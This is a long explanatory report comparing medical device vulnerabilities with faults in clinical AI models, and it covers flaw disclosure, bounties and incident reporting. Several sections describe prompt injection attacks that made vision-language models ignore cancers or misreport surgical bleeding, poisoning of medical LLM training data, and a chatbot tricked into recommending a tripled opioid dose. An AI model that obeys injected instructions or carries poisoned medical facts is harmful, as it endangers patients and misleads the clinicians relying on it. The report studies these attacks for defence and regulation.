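### A pump that obeys strangers and a chatbot that gives bad advice

Device security rules are mostly written for flaws that are in a particular piece of software and that someone can remove. Hospira's LifeCare pump had such a flaw, because it didn't properly check who was sending it a drug library. If a hospital's chatbot for answering patients' questions about their medicines occasionally recommended a dangerous dose, that would also be a fault, but a much harder one to deal with.

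An engineer can point to the place in the pump's code where the check is missing. A language model computes each answer from billions of internal numbers, and the dangerous dose isn't stored in any one of them. The model's developer may learn which questions tend to produce the bad answer, but usually can't find a faulty part to replace.

The pump's flaw is also easy to reproduce, because the same forged file will work every time. Older AI devices have this advantage too. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) describes models that don't generate content as generally reproducible, even if nobody can fully explain them. But a generative model may give different answers to the same question, and slightly rewording the question can also change the answer.

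Suppose the chatbot gives the dangerous dose in one of every 200 replies to a certain question. A tester who asks the question 50 times has a 78% chance of never seeing the fault (0.995⁵⁰). The tester would need about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If 10,000 patients ask the question, about 50 will get the dangerous answer.

Developers also have difficulty showing that a fix to an AI model is complete. The pump's manufacturer can send every drug library through one signature check and confirm that the pump rejects unsigned files. Someone may later find a way around the check, but the manufacturer can say exactly what the patch does. If the chatbot's developer retrains it on 500 questions it answered badly, good answers to those questions don't show that it will answer the next patient's question safely. The FDA considers it "unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable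 input" to a generative model.

The pump's missing check does no harm until someone exploits it, but the chatbot can endanger a patient who asks an ordinary question.

Finally, a fault in a foundation model can affect every product built on it, much as the URGENT/11 flaws affected every device that contained IPnet. Biasin and colleagues warn that an attack on a shared model can cause damage at scale instead of on one local network. The device maker is responsible for the finished product's safety but often can't inspect or repair the model, because another company controls it. The danger still varies between products. A dose made up by the model is more dangerous in software that orders drugs than in software that drafts a letter for a doctor to check.

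These are partly differences of degree, and one kind of fault can lead to the other. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, describe how attackers could feed false data to an AI device through vulnerable connected equipment, causing a wrong diagnosis or treatment. Manufacturers find this hard to anticipate because some of these systems are only fully assembled in use. Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues demonstrated such an attack in a case study. A missing authentication check in a cheap sensor could therefore cause a well-tested model to produce dangerous results.

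### Attacks on models that read medical images

Researchers were attacking medical image classifiers before chatbots became common. In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues showed in *Science* that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier call a harmless mole malignant. The same year, Mirsky and colleagues used AI to add lung tumours to some CT scans and remove them from others. The altered scans fooled three radiologists as well as detection software, so this attack didn't depend on a weakness in the AI reading them. A digital signature from the scanner would have revealed the changes.

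Later experiments used prompt injection, which is placing text or images in a model's input to make it follow instructions its operator did not intend. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested four general-purpose models on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. The images included liver scans, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy pictures and microscope slides. In 594 attacks, the team added instructions to ignore the cancer in the text accompanying the image, in the image itself or in the image shown before it. Some instructions were so faint or small that a person would probably miss them.

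*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 100 video clips of operations and endoscopies. The models had to perform eight tasks, such as detecting bleeding, finding polyps and spotting a surgical sponge. The table shows the results for false text that stayed on screen throughout each clip, alongside Clusmann and colleagues' results for all their attacks.

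| Model | Test | Errors without an attack | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Missed cancers | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Missed cancers | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | Missed cancers | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | Missed cancers | 41% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Wrong answers on surgical video | 20% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Wrong answers on surgical video | 26% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | Wrong answers on surgical video | 30% | 84% |
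| o4-mini-high | Wrong answers on surgical video | 35% | 76% |

In the attacks on surgical video, false text could make a model miss real bleeding or report bleeding that wasn't there. On clips without bleeding, Qwen's accuracy fell from 70% to 3%. Text disguised as ordinary information from the surgical equipment also reduced accuracy, though by less for most of the models.

Both studies have limits. Clusmann and colleagues used only 18 patients, all with cancer, and asked the models to describe each image rather than look for tumours. None of the eight models was an authorised medical device. All date from 2025 or earlier, and there seems to be no comparable published test of models from late 2026. Newer models may be more resistant, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than its predecessor, though it still got half the answers wrong.

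The attacks also require access to the image before the model reads it, which an attacker might get through a malicious browser extension, an outside imaging provider or the connection between an endoscope and the model. Ordinary security measures, such as authenticated connections and signed images, would block some of these routes. They would do less against instructions hidden in a web page or clinical note that the model is supposed to read. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes this risk as often more pressing than poisoned training data for tools already in use.

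Defences inside the model were less reliable. Clusmann and colleagues tried instructing the models to behave ethically, having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer, and combining the two. None of these defences worked for three of the models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instructions cut the success rate of attacks from 65% to 28%. That was the best result the team achieved, but a pump that still accepted 28% of forged commands would not be considered patched.

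### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also tamper with a model before anyone uses it. Alber and colleagues tested this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) by making medical misinformation 0.001% of a language model's training data. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8%, while the model's scores on standard language tests did not change. A manufacturer that relied on those tests would not have detected the tampering.

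The team also built a filter that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 92% of the harmful content, though about one in five of its warnings was a false alarm. The filter is separate from the model, so it works even if nobody finds the poisoned data, but it can only check claims that the database covers.

An earlier experiment required much more access. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers planted false medical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's internal numbers, and confirmed the method on 1,025 false statements. The model performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks. An attacker would need a copy of the model and a way to get the altered version into a hospital. Signing the model file could stop that substitution, but it would not protect against poisoned training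 data, because the developer would be signing an already corrupted model.

Both experiments show what an attacker could do, but neither measures how often anyone tries. Poisoning seems a poor way to harm a particular patient, because the attacker can't easily control who asks the relevant question. More plausibly, an attacker would use it to spread a false claim widely, or a developer would poison a model accidentally by training it on misinformation already online.

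### The threats in the FDA's draft guidance

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices with a section on cybersecurity. It covers seven threats, according to National Law Review's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* (2025):

- **Data poisoning:** someone deliberately adds false or altered data.
- **Model inversion and theft:** someone works out details of a model or copies it.
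- **Model evasion:** someone crafts an input to deceive the model, as Finlayson and colleagues did.
- **Data leakage:** sensitive data gets out.
- **Overfitting:** the model fits its training examples too closely and does worse on new patients.
- **Model bias:** the model's errors are skewed, for instance because someone manipulated its training data.
- **Performance drift:** the model does worse because the underlying data has changed.

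Overfitting, bias and drift often happen without an attacker. The FDA has reason to list them, since an attacker could cause them on purpose, but a manufacturer that treated them only as security problems would miss most cases. Prompt injection isn't listed separately, although it arguably counts as a form of evasion.

The law firm Faegre Drinker says the FDA wants manufacturers to address these risks in submissions for cyber devices. According to Blue Goat Cyber, the guidance was still a draft on 22 October 2026, so the list isn't final.

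### Failures without an attacker

Clinical AI models make many mistakes even when no one attacks them. In Clusmann and colleagues' study, all the models sometimes described a spleen, kidneys or a pancreas that was not in the picture, an error known as hallucination. *Navigating the unseen peril* cites a study in which a chatbot invented cancer treatment suggestions in 13 of 104 cases. About a third of its recommended treatments conflicted with American cancer guidelines, and the errors were hard to spot because it mixed bad suggestions with good ones. That study is too old to give an error rate for current models.

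A model can also get worse after a hospital starts using it. If the hospital buys a new scanner or begins treating different patients, the model's input may no longer resemble the data it was trained on. This is called drift, and hospitals need to keep monitoring the model to detect it.

Over-reliance by clinicians makes every other failure more dangerous. In a hypothetical example, a model makes 20 serious errors in 1,000 cases and the supervising doctor catches 18, so two reach patients. After months of mostly good answers, the doctor checks less carefully and catches only ten, so five times as many errors reach patients even though the model hasn't changed. A doctor's review is therefore an incomplete safeguard unless someone measures how many errors the doctor catches.

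The cancer experiment allows a rough comparison between attacks and ordinary mistakes. GPT-4o missed 22% of cancers without an attack, and attacks raised the miss rate by 67 percentage points. Attackers would have to tamper with about a third of all images (22 ÷ 67) to cause as many missed cancers as the model's own errors do. The share is 43% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 80% for Reka Core, and 100% for Claude 3 Opus. Nobody has reported tampering on close to that scale.

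As models improve, attacks can account for a larger share of missed cancers. If a model missed only 1% of cancers but an attack still raised that rate by 40 percentage points, tampering with one image in 40 would double the number of missed cancers. Unlike random errors, an attack could also target a particular patient or hit many hospitals on the same day.

Records from actual use also suggest that most problems are ordinary failures rather than attacks. In an analysis of FDA adverse event reports on devices with machine learning, more than 80% of events involved problems acquiring data, which left the device with missing or incorrect data. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of someone harming a patient by attacking a clinical AI model. Adverse event reports are poor at revealing attacks, and these reports provide little evidence about language models, which the FDA has hardly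 begun to authorise. Still, a hospital today should probably spend first on preventing bad images, wrong answers and inattentive review.

### Mindgard's test of Doctronic

The closest AI equivalent of the pump demonstrations came in 2026. That January, Utah became the first state to let an AI system renew routine prescriptions, in a trial with the company Doctronic. The same month, the security company Mindgard tested Doctronic's public chatbot. Mindgard fed it false regulatory news and got it to triple a dose of the opioid OxyContin, recommend methamphetamine as a treatment and state that COVID-19 vaccines had been suspended, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026). Mindgard's chief product officer, Aaron Portnoy, called such systems "some of the easiest things that I've broken in my entire career". Mindgard said the flaws persisted after it alerted Doctronic.

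Doctronic replied that Mindgard had tested the wrong system. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, said in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026) that the Utah version could only renew existing prescriptions for drugs on a list of 190, with doses checked against outside databases. The programme excluded controlled substances such as OxyContin. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said his company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed. Both sides agreed that the weakness was common to large language models.

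Mindgard showed that the chatbot could produce dangerous text, but not that anyone could get a dangerous prescription from it. Jay Radcliffe's evidence in 2011 was stronger, because his pump did stop. Pavelle's defence is plausible, since a fixed list of drugs would block an OxyContin prescription whatever the chatbot wrote. But that defence comes from the company, and Mindgard sells AI security tools. A test of the Utah system by outside experts would help settle whether it could issue a dangerous prescription. Bishop Fox's team tested the attack on St. Jude's defibrillators in this way, although it was working for Muddy Waters' lawyers.

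### Have these experiments moved regulators?

Demonstrations of faults in clinical AI models have so far had much less visible effect than the device demonstrations. In March 2026, 11 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to stop the Doctronic trial, but they cited side effects and drug interactions, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The board's head said its members had learned of the trial from the news. Utah's AI office said it had known before the trial began about the type of risk Mindgard found.

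In October, Utah went further and approved software from another company, Nolla Health, to write initial prescriptions for acne under physician oversight (Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). By then there were four such trials, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on (Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

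The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices proposes testing whether a device resists prompt injection and answers consistently over repeated runs, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Innolitics traces the FDA paper to an advisory committee meeting in November 2024, more than a year before Mindgard's test, though published experiments may have helped put prompt injection on the agency's agenda. The discussion paper is not guidance, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

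Several differences could explain the weaker response:

| | Pump and implant demonstrations | Journal experiments on medical AI | Mindgard's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Security conferences, national press and members of Congress | Mostly researchers and doctors | Technology and health press, state officials |
| What people saw | A pump stopping or delivering a full dose | Error rates | Dangerous advice on a screen |
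| Product | Usually a named device that patients used | General models not authorised for the task | A named chatbot, but perhaps not the version that renews prescriptions |
| Possible fix | Authentication | Partial defences | Limits on what the software can do with the chatbot's answers |

Vividness probably matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. A legislator can easily understand a tripled opioid dose, and Mindgard's test influenced the debate. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) cited the test to argue that the FDA should set the rules instead of a state commerce department. But two members of Congress asked for a federal review within eleven days of Radcliffe's talk, and nothing similar seems to have followed Mindgard's report.

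One reason may be that nobody disputed the FDA's authority over insulin pumps. Doctronic's executives regard their product as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Some experts think the product now falls under the FDA's authority. A demonstration puts less pressure on an agency that can say the product may not be its responsibility.

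It may also be too early to judge. The FDA took six years after the 2008 defibrillator study to finalise its first premarket security guidance, and Congress took another eight years to pass a statute. Most of the AI experiments are less than two years old.

A more lasting obstacle is that these faults have no complete fix. After the pump demonstrations, regulators could ask manufacturers to add authentication. They can't usefully require that a language model never give unsafe advice, but they can ask for ordinary software that limits what happens when it does. Innolitics describes UpDoc, a product the FDA cleared in December 2025, as having this design, with a conversational model on the outside and a fixed protocol inside. UpDoc seems to be an exception to the September 2026 counts by Mesko and MedTech Dive, which found no device on the market that used generative AI in a regulated way.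 Engineers can find a fixed protocol in the code and test it with forged requests, as they would a pump's authentication check, but the protocol protects patients only from the dangers its designers thought to include.

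## Disclosing flaws in devices and in AI models

### From a private report to a public advisory

A researcher who finds a flaw in a device has to tell someone who can fix it, but not attackers. The usual solution is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the researcher reports the flaw privately, the manufacturer prepares a fix, and both publish on an agreed date. Two international standards, both recognised by the FDA, describe the manufacturer's side. ISO/IEC 29147 covers dealings with outsiders, such as receiving reports and publishing advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers internal work, from investigating a report to releasing a fix.

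Suppose a researcher discovers that a hospital infusion pump accepts a drug library from anyone on the network. The procedure would normally go like this:

1. The researcher writes to the manufacturer's security contact, giving the pump's model, its software version and the steps that reproduce the flaw. If nobody replies, the researcher can turn to a coordinator such as CISA or the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University.
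2. The manufacturer acknowledges the report, reproduces the flaw and checks whether its other pumps use the same software. The flaw receives a CVE number, a public identifier that lets everyone refer to the same problem.
3. The manufacturer scores the flaw's severity, usually with CVSS. Since CVSS was not written with patients in mind, the nonprofit MITRE produced a guide to applying it to medical devices. The manufacturer also decides whether the risk is controlled or uncontrolled.
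4. The manufacturer writes and tests a patch. If that will take a while, it works out interim protections, such as disconnecting the pump.
5. On the agreed date, the manufacturer and CISA publish advisories that list the affected versions, the score and the fix, and usually credit the researcher. The FDA may add a warning of its own if patients could be hurt.
6. The manufacturer notifies hospitals directly and through groups such as Health-ISAC. Each hospital then has to find its affected pumps and protect them.

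CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* calls a similar outline "very idealized". A common complication is that the manufacturer stops responding. Some researchers then publish on their own, which CERT/CC accepts, though it recommends sending the manufacturer a draft first. If a manufacturer doesn't respond or won't agree to a reasonable timetable, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after first trying to contact it.

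A deadline stops a manufacturer from delaying forever, but 45 days is short for a medical device. St. Jude needed more than four months to patch its bedside monitor. CERT/CC's *CVD Guide*, which draws on nearly three decades of coordinating such cases, doesn't prescribe a single right approach. This flexibility seems necessary, as long as the manufacturer has to justify taking extra time.

### From no contact to a legal duty

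When Jay Radcliffe found a flaw in his insulin pump in 2011, he did not know how to alert the FDA, according to the Bloomberg story *Medical Device Hackers Find Government Ally to Pressure Industry* (2013). By 2013 the agency was inviting researchers to report flaws to it, after what Fierce Biotech's *FDA lends an ear to medical device hackers* called "years of inaction". Radcliffe met FDA officials that year and decided to send them his next finding.

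This one concerned a pump from Animas, a division of Johnson & Johnson. Radcliffe said that after a battery change, the pump failed to count the insulin it had just delivered, so it could recommend too large a dose. He blamed the problem for two episodes of low blood sugar. Animas planned no changes, replying that the reset was intentional and that the manual explained how to recalibrate the pump.

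The FDA required companies to answer the agency within 45 days of learning about a complaint, but not to answer the person who complained. Radcliffe credited the agency with getting him a high-level discussion with Animas and a paper trail, though he did not get a fix. The case involved no attacker, so it is more like a chatbot's wrong answer than like his 2011 demonstration.

In 2016 Radcliffe reported security flaws in another Animas pump, and this time the company worked with him for months before publication. That October, Johnson & Johnson sent about 114,000 patients a warning that explained how to reduce the risk, for example by turning off the pump's radio.

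Manufacturers of new cyber devices now have to include a procedure for coordinated disclosure in their premarket submissions. The FDA's February 2026 guidance says the procedure could cover flaws that researchers or software suppliers report, flaws the manufacturer finds itself, and steps for informing users and patients. A researcher in Radcliffe's position today should therefore be able to find someone to contact.

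Section 524B still sets no deadline for a manufacturer to answer a researcher, and it doesn't require the manufacturer to agree that a flaw exists, so the dispute over the battery change could end the same way today.

### Legal protection for device researchers

A researcher may also worry about being sued. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, including the software in a pump. The ban can apply even to the pump's owner, but every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights.

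In 2015 the Librarian exempted good-faith security research on several kinds of product, including implants and their personal monitoring systems, as long as no patient was using the device. Most of this exemption took effect a year later. The exemption left out most hospital equipment, but in 2018 the Librarian extended it to software on any lawfully acquired device, and renewed it in 2021 and 2024.

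The research exemption will probably continue. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend keeping all but one of the existing exemptions until October 2030. The one left out, for medical device repair, drew enough opposition that it has to go through the full process again. That matters to hospitals that service their own equipment, but it does not threaten the research exemption.

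The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which bans unauthorised access to computers, creates a separate risk. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, the Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would stop bringing charges under the Act over good-faith security research. But that policy doesn't prevent a company from suing.

Many companies therefore publish a "safe harbour" statement. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ* explains that the statement treats good-faith research as authorised and protects it from legal action by the company. HackerOne hosts programmes for reporting flaws, and considers a safe harbour statement a necessary first step for any such programme. But the statement binds only the company that offers it. A pump manufacturer can't make promises for the supplier of the pump's operating system, or for a hospital whose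 network the researcher enters.

Supervised testing avoids most of these problems. At the Biohacking Village, part of the annual DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas, manufacturers lend devices to researchers who agree to report what they find privately. The manufacturers' engineers can watch the tests and ask questions, and nobody is relying on the devices for treatment. The FDA has encouraged manufacturers to take part in this kind of testing with researchers. An FDA official said in a news column carried by Jewish World Review that outsiders could "kick the tires" for companies without testers of their own. But manufacturers choose what to bring, so a company with a badly protected pump can stay away.

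### What an AI flaw report has to contain

Software researchers usually report vulnerabilities, but many AI problems don't fit that word. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader term "flaw" for conditions or behaviours that allow a system to violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. A flaw need not involve an attacker or have harmed anyone yet. The definition covers a chatbot that sometimes recommends a dangerous dose, as well as one that obeys instructions hidden in an image.

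A report on the pump could consist of one forged file and a few lines of explanation. A report on the chatbot needs more:

| | Pump that accepts forged drug libraries | Chatbot that sometimes gives a dangerous dose |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Pump model and software version | AI model and version, the product containing it, and how the reporter reached it |
| Settings | Network configuration | The operator's instructions, the earlier conversation, any documents supplied, and settings that control how much answers vary |
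| Evidence | A file that works every time | The exact question, the number of attempts and the number of dangerous answers |
| Correct behaviour | Rejects the file | The policy, product label or clinical guideline that the answer violated |
| Test of the fix | The pump rejects forged files | Many new attempts, including rewordings |

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model and version, how the reporter accessed it, and where the reporter is located, because laws differ by place. Most of the 12 reporting systems the team examined collected only the model's name or left the other details to a free-text box. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. A long form saves the developer time but may discourage people from reporting.

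The number of attempts matters because a rate from a few trials is very uncertain. If a pharmacist asks the chatbot the same question 20 times and gets three dangerous answers, the observed rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. With 30 dangerous answers in 200 attempts, the observed rate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 10% to 21%.

Repeated trials matter after a fix too. If retraining reduces the rate of dangerous answers from 15% to 5%, a developer who asks the question only 20 times still has a 36% chance of seeing none and might close the report.

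Some AI developers don't accept reports of flaws that appear only some of the time. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies and found five that excluded certain flaws for lack of reproducibility. Meta, for example, excluded problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". This is a sensible way to filter out mistaken reports about ordinary software, but it would also exclude real dangers in AI, such as a chatbot that recommends a harmful dose once in 200 replies. Requiring a minimum number of trials would be a better filter.

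In August 2024, researchers tried out AI flaw reporting at DEF CON by inviting hackers to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model, and having a panel judge the reports. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that technical, legal and ethical problems forced the panel to adjust its criteria during the event.

The trial tested *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, a proposal by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee. It includes an independent panel to settle disputes and an extended "model card", a document stating what a model is for and how it performs. The card matters because nobody can say whether an answer is a flaw without knowing what the developer claimed the model could do. This judgment is easier for medical devices because manufacturers have to state an intended use.

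### Who should receive the report?

Suppose a doctor finds that a hospital's AI assistant sometimes recommends a dangerous dose. One company developed the underlying model, a second built the assistant, and the hospital connected it to patient records. The hospital can stop using the assistant immediately. The assistant's manufacturer can add a fixed limit on doses and, if the assistant is a medical device, may have to report the problem to the FDA. The model's developer can retrain the model and warn other companies that use it.

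It is usually best to report the flaw first to the assistant's manufacturer, which is responsible for the finished product and can often add a safeguard without waiting for a new model. But the manufacturer may not know which other products use the model, just as a pump manufacturer couldn't know every product that contained IPnet. If it keeps the report to itself, the same dangerous answer could appear in another company's assistant.

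Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers shared flaw reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same flaw. None of the 12 reporting systems belonged to a health regulator. Eight had some process for sharing reports with other organisations, and only three allowed anonymous reports. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels existed.

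*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, had proposed a remedy: standard flaw reports and rules of conduct for researchers, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection, and shared infrastructure to send each report to everyone it affects. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a coordination centre could use tags to direct the reports. Meta might subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", one of its models, while a government agency might subscribe to those about cybersecurity. The FDA could presumably follow reports about medical products in the same way.

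FLARE-AI is a working version of part of the proposal. A reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system stops the normal report and gives special guidance, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise the reporter fills in at least six fields, downloads a machine-readable report and chooses which organisations should receive it.

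Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations while developing the system, and security researchers tried prototypes on flaws they had already found. This is decent evidence that people can use the form, but it doesn't show that developers will fix flaws faster. The team left for future work flaws that spread through the AI supply chain, which are particularly important when a medical product depends on another company's model.

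### When publication helps attackers more than patients

Publishing a flaw helps patients if someone can use the information to protect them. A hospital that reads about a vulnerable pump can disconnect it, and that protection may justify the risk of also informing attackers. For AI models, whether publication is worth that risk depends on the flaw.

If a chatbot recommends dangerous doses in response to ordinary questions, there is little reason to keep the flaw secret. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning about it, while doctors who know can check the chatbot's answers or stop using it. The developer needs a short period to confirm the flaw, but delaying disclosure until it is completely fixed could expose patients for months, and a complete fix might never come.

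Prompt injection is different because the finder can withhold the exact words that make a model ignore a tumour and still publish what a hospital mainly needs to know: which products are affected, how often the attack works and how to block it. The exact words would be useful to an attacker, so the finder can give them only to the developers. Halperin and colleagues made a similar choice in 2008, when they left out details that would have helped someone attack a defibrillator.

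Disclosure is hardest when an attack works on models from several developers. If the finder tells only one developer, a published fix may expose the others. Telling all of them takes longer and increases the chance of a leak. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI stores no reports by default.

How a flaw should be disclosed also depends on how the developer distributes the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every customer at once, though outsiders may then be unable to reproduce the original flaw. If anyone can download the model, old copies remain in use and the developer can't force their owners to update. Some of those copies will never be made safe, so it makes more sense to publish an attack once hospitals can protect patients, for instance when the product has a fixed dose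 limit, than to wait for every copy to be updated.

Withholding an attack method also prevents outsiders from checking the finder's claim, as happened with Barnaby Jack's long-range attacks on heart implants. A finder can partly solve this problem by letting an independent tester repeat the attack in private. Withholding the method achieves little if it is already on social media, yet only CERT/CC's and Google's forms asked whether the reporter had already published the flaw.

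### Bounties and safe harbours for AI research

Many companies encourage people to report flaws by paying for the reports, an arrangement called a "bug bounty". By August 2025, 40% of the AI companies that Piao and colleagues studied ran a bug bounty, while 36% had no public way to report a flaw. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that develop models, 48% mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no reporting channel.

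The policies that mentioned AI were much more likely to accept security problems than dangerous answers:

| Type of flaw | Policies accepting it | Policies excluding it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model theft | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

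The companies' reasons for exclusions included that the behaviour was expected, had no demonstrable security impact or could not be patched. Google pointed out that a jailbreak affects only the "user's own session". That is a good reason not to treat rude chatbot replies as a security emergency, but it is less reassuring when the user is a doctor, because a dangerous answer can affect a patient.

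Paying for every hallucination would also be impractical, since people could produce them endlessly. Some developers have separate channels for harmful answers. OpenAI, for example, has a bounty programme for security flaws and a content form for safety incidents. Separate channels are reasonable if someone investigates both kinds of report with similar care. But a pharmacist who finds a dangerous dose in a model's answer may not know which channel to use, and the forms from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each cover only that company's systems.

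Researchers also need to know that a developer won't punish them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* summarises a 2024 proposal for wider legal protection. At the time, developers' safe harbours covered security research but not research on safety or trustworthiness. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, which describes the same study, reports that none of the seven leading developers examined offered comprehensive protection and that companies often suspended researchers who reported flaws.

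Written policies, at least, had improved by 2025. Piao and colleagues found safe harbour clauses in 67% of policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of other policies. Some of these clauses may not cover safety research, so the percentages don't show how many researchers have full protection. Anthropic asked for "any reports on model safety concerns", although its bounty for safety flaws was open only to invited researchers, according to Longpre and colleagues.

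In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI testing. CyberScoop reports that the safe harbour covers research on safety and other "unexpected" behaviour, so it could protect someone who tests a chatbot for dangerous medical advice. Companies choose whether to adopt it, and HackerOne earns money by hosting their programmes, so it has a reason to make the terms acceptable to them.

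### Copyright law and AI research

AI researchers also asked for a copyright exemption. In October 2024 the Copyright Office refused to exempt "trustworthiness" research on AI systems, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the Register, Shira Perlmutter, accepted that trustworthy AI was important but concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their online platforms, not from the copyright ban. She thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to help. The NTIA disagreed and supported an exemption similar to the one for security research.

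The Register pointed to a real difference between pumps and hosted AI models. Radcliffe could keep testing a pump he owned even if Medtronic objected, so permission to break the pump's software lock was valuable. A researcher who tests a model over the internet needs an account, and a copyright exemption wouldn't stop the developer from closing it. The exemption might still have reassured researchers who feared a lawsuit. But the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) explained in its final rule that the Register recommends an exemption only when most of the evidence supports it, so the refusal doesn't mean the Register thought the research was harmful.

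Device researchers may already have some protection when they examine an AI model inside a product they own. The existing exemption covers good-faith work on security flaws in software, which could include testing for prompt injection. Whether it covers testing for biased or inaccurate diagnoses is less clear.

The Copyright Office has not granted an AI exemption since. The deadline to petition for new exemptions in the 2027 round was 24 August 2026. The Office sorted the petitions into ten classes, and the first comments are due on 7 December. Unless one of those classes leads to an AI exemption, researchers will probably have to wait until the 2030 round.

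### AI failures in the FDA's adverse event database

A flaw report can come before anyone is hurt, while an incident report describes something that has already happened. In the United States, most incident reports about AI-enabled devices go into MAUDE, the FDA's adverse event database.

When the FDA had authorised 950 AI medical devices, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined how well this works for them and concluded that the existing system was not good enough to assess their safety and effectiveness. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* notes that underreporting limits MAUDE for software as it does for other devices.

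Even the reports that people do file may be hard to find. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted reports published up to August 2024 into 27 broad categories of device problem. One category covers both ordinary software and AI systems, so a frozen screen and a missed tumour could end up in the same group. Investigators would have to read the descriptions to tell them apart, and a description helps only if its writer realised that the AI was at fault.

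In a 2023 study, Lyell and colleagues read the descriptions in 266 reports on devices that used machine learning. Only 7% of the events involved the way people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to harm someone as the other events. Counting reports alone would therefore have drawn attention away from some of the most dangerous problems.

It is also hard to tell from reports on individual cases that a model has got worse. Suppose a manufacturer states that its software detects 90% of cancers. In 1,000 patients with cancer, it should miss about 100, and a doctor may reasonably see each miss as an expected error, not a malfunction worth reporting. If the detection rate falls to 80%, the software will miss about 200, but each miss will still look like the earlier ones. To notice the decline, someone would have to count the misses and compare the rate with the manufacturer's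 claim.

### New duties to report AI incidents

Lawmakers have also created reporting duties specifically for AI. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with a very large amount of computation.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
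|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Device manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | Generally 30 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days, or less for deaths and some other incidents |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents and possible remedies | Without undue delay |
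| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

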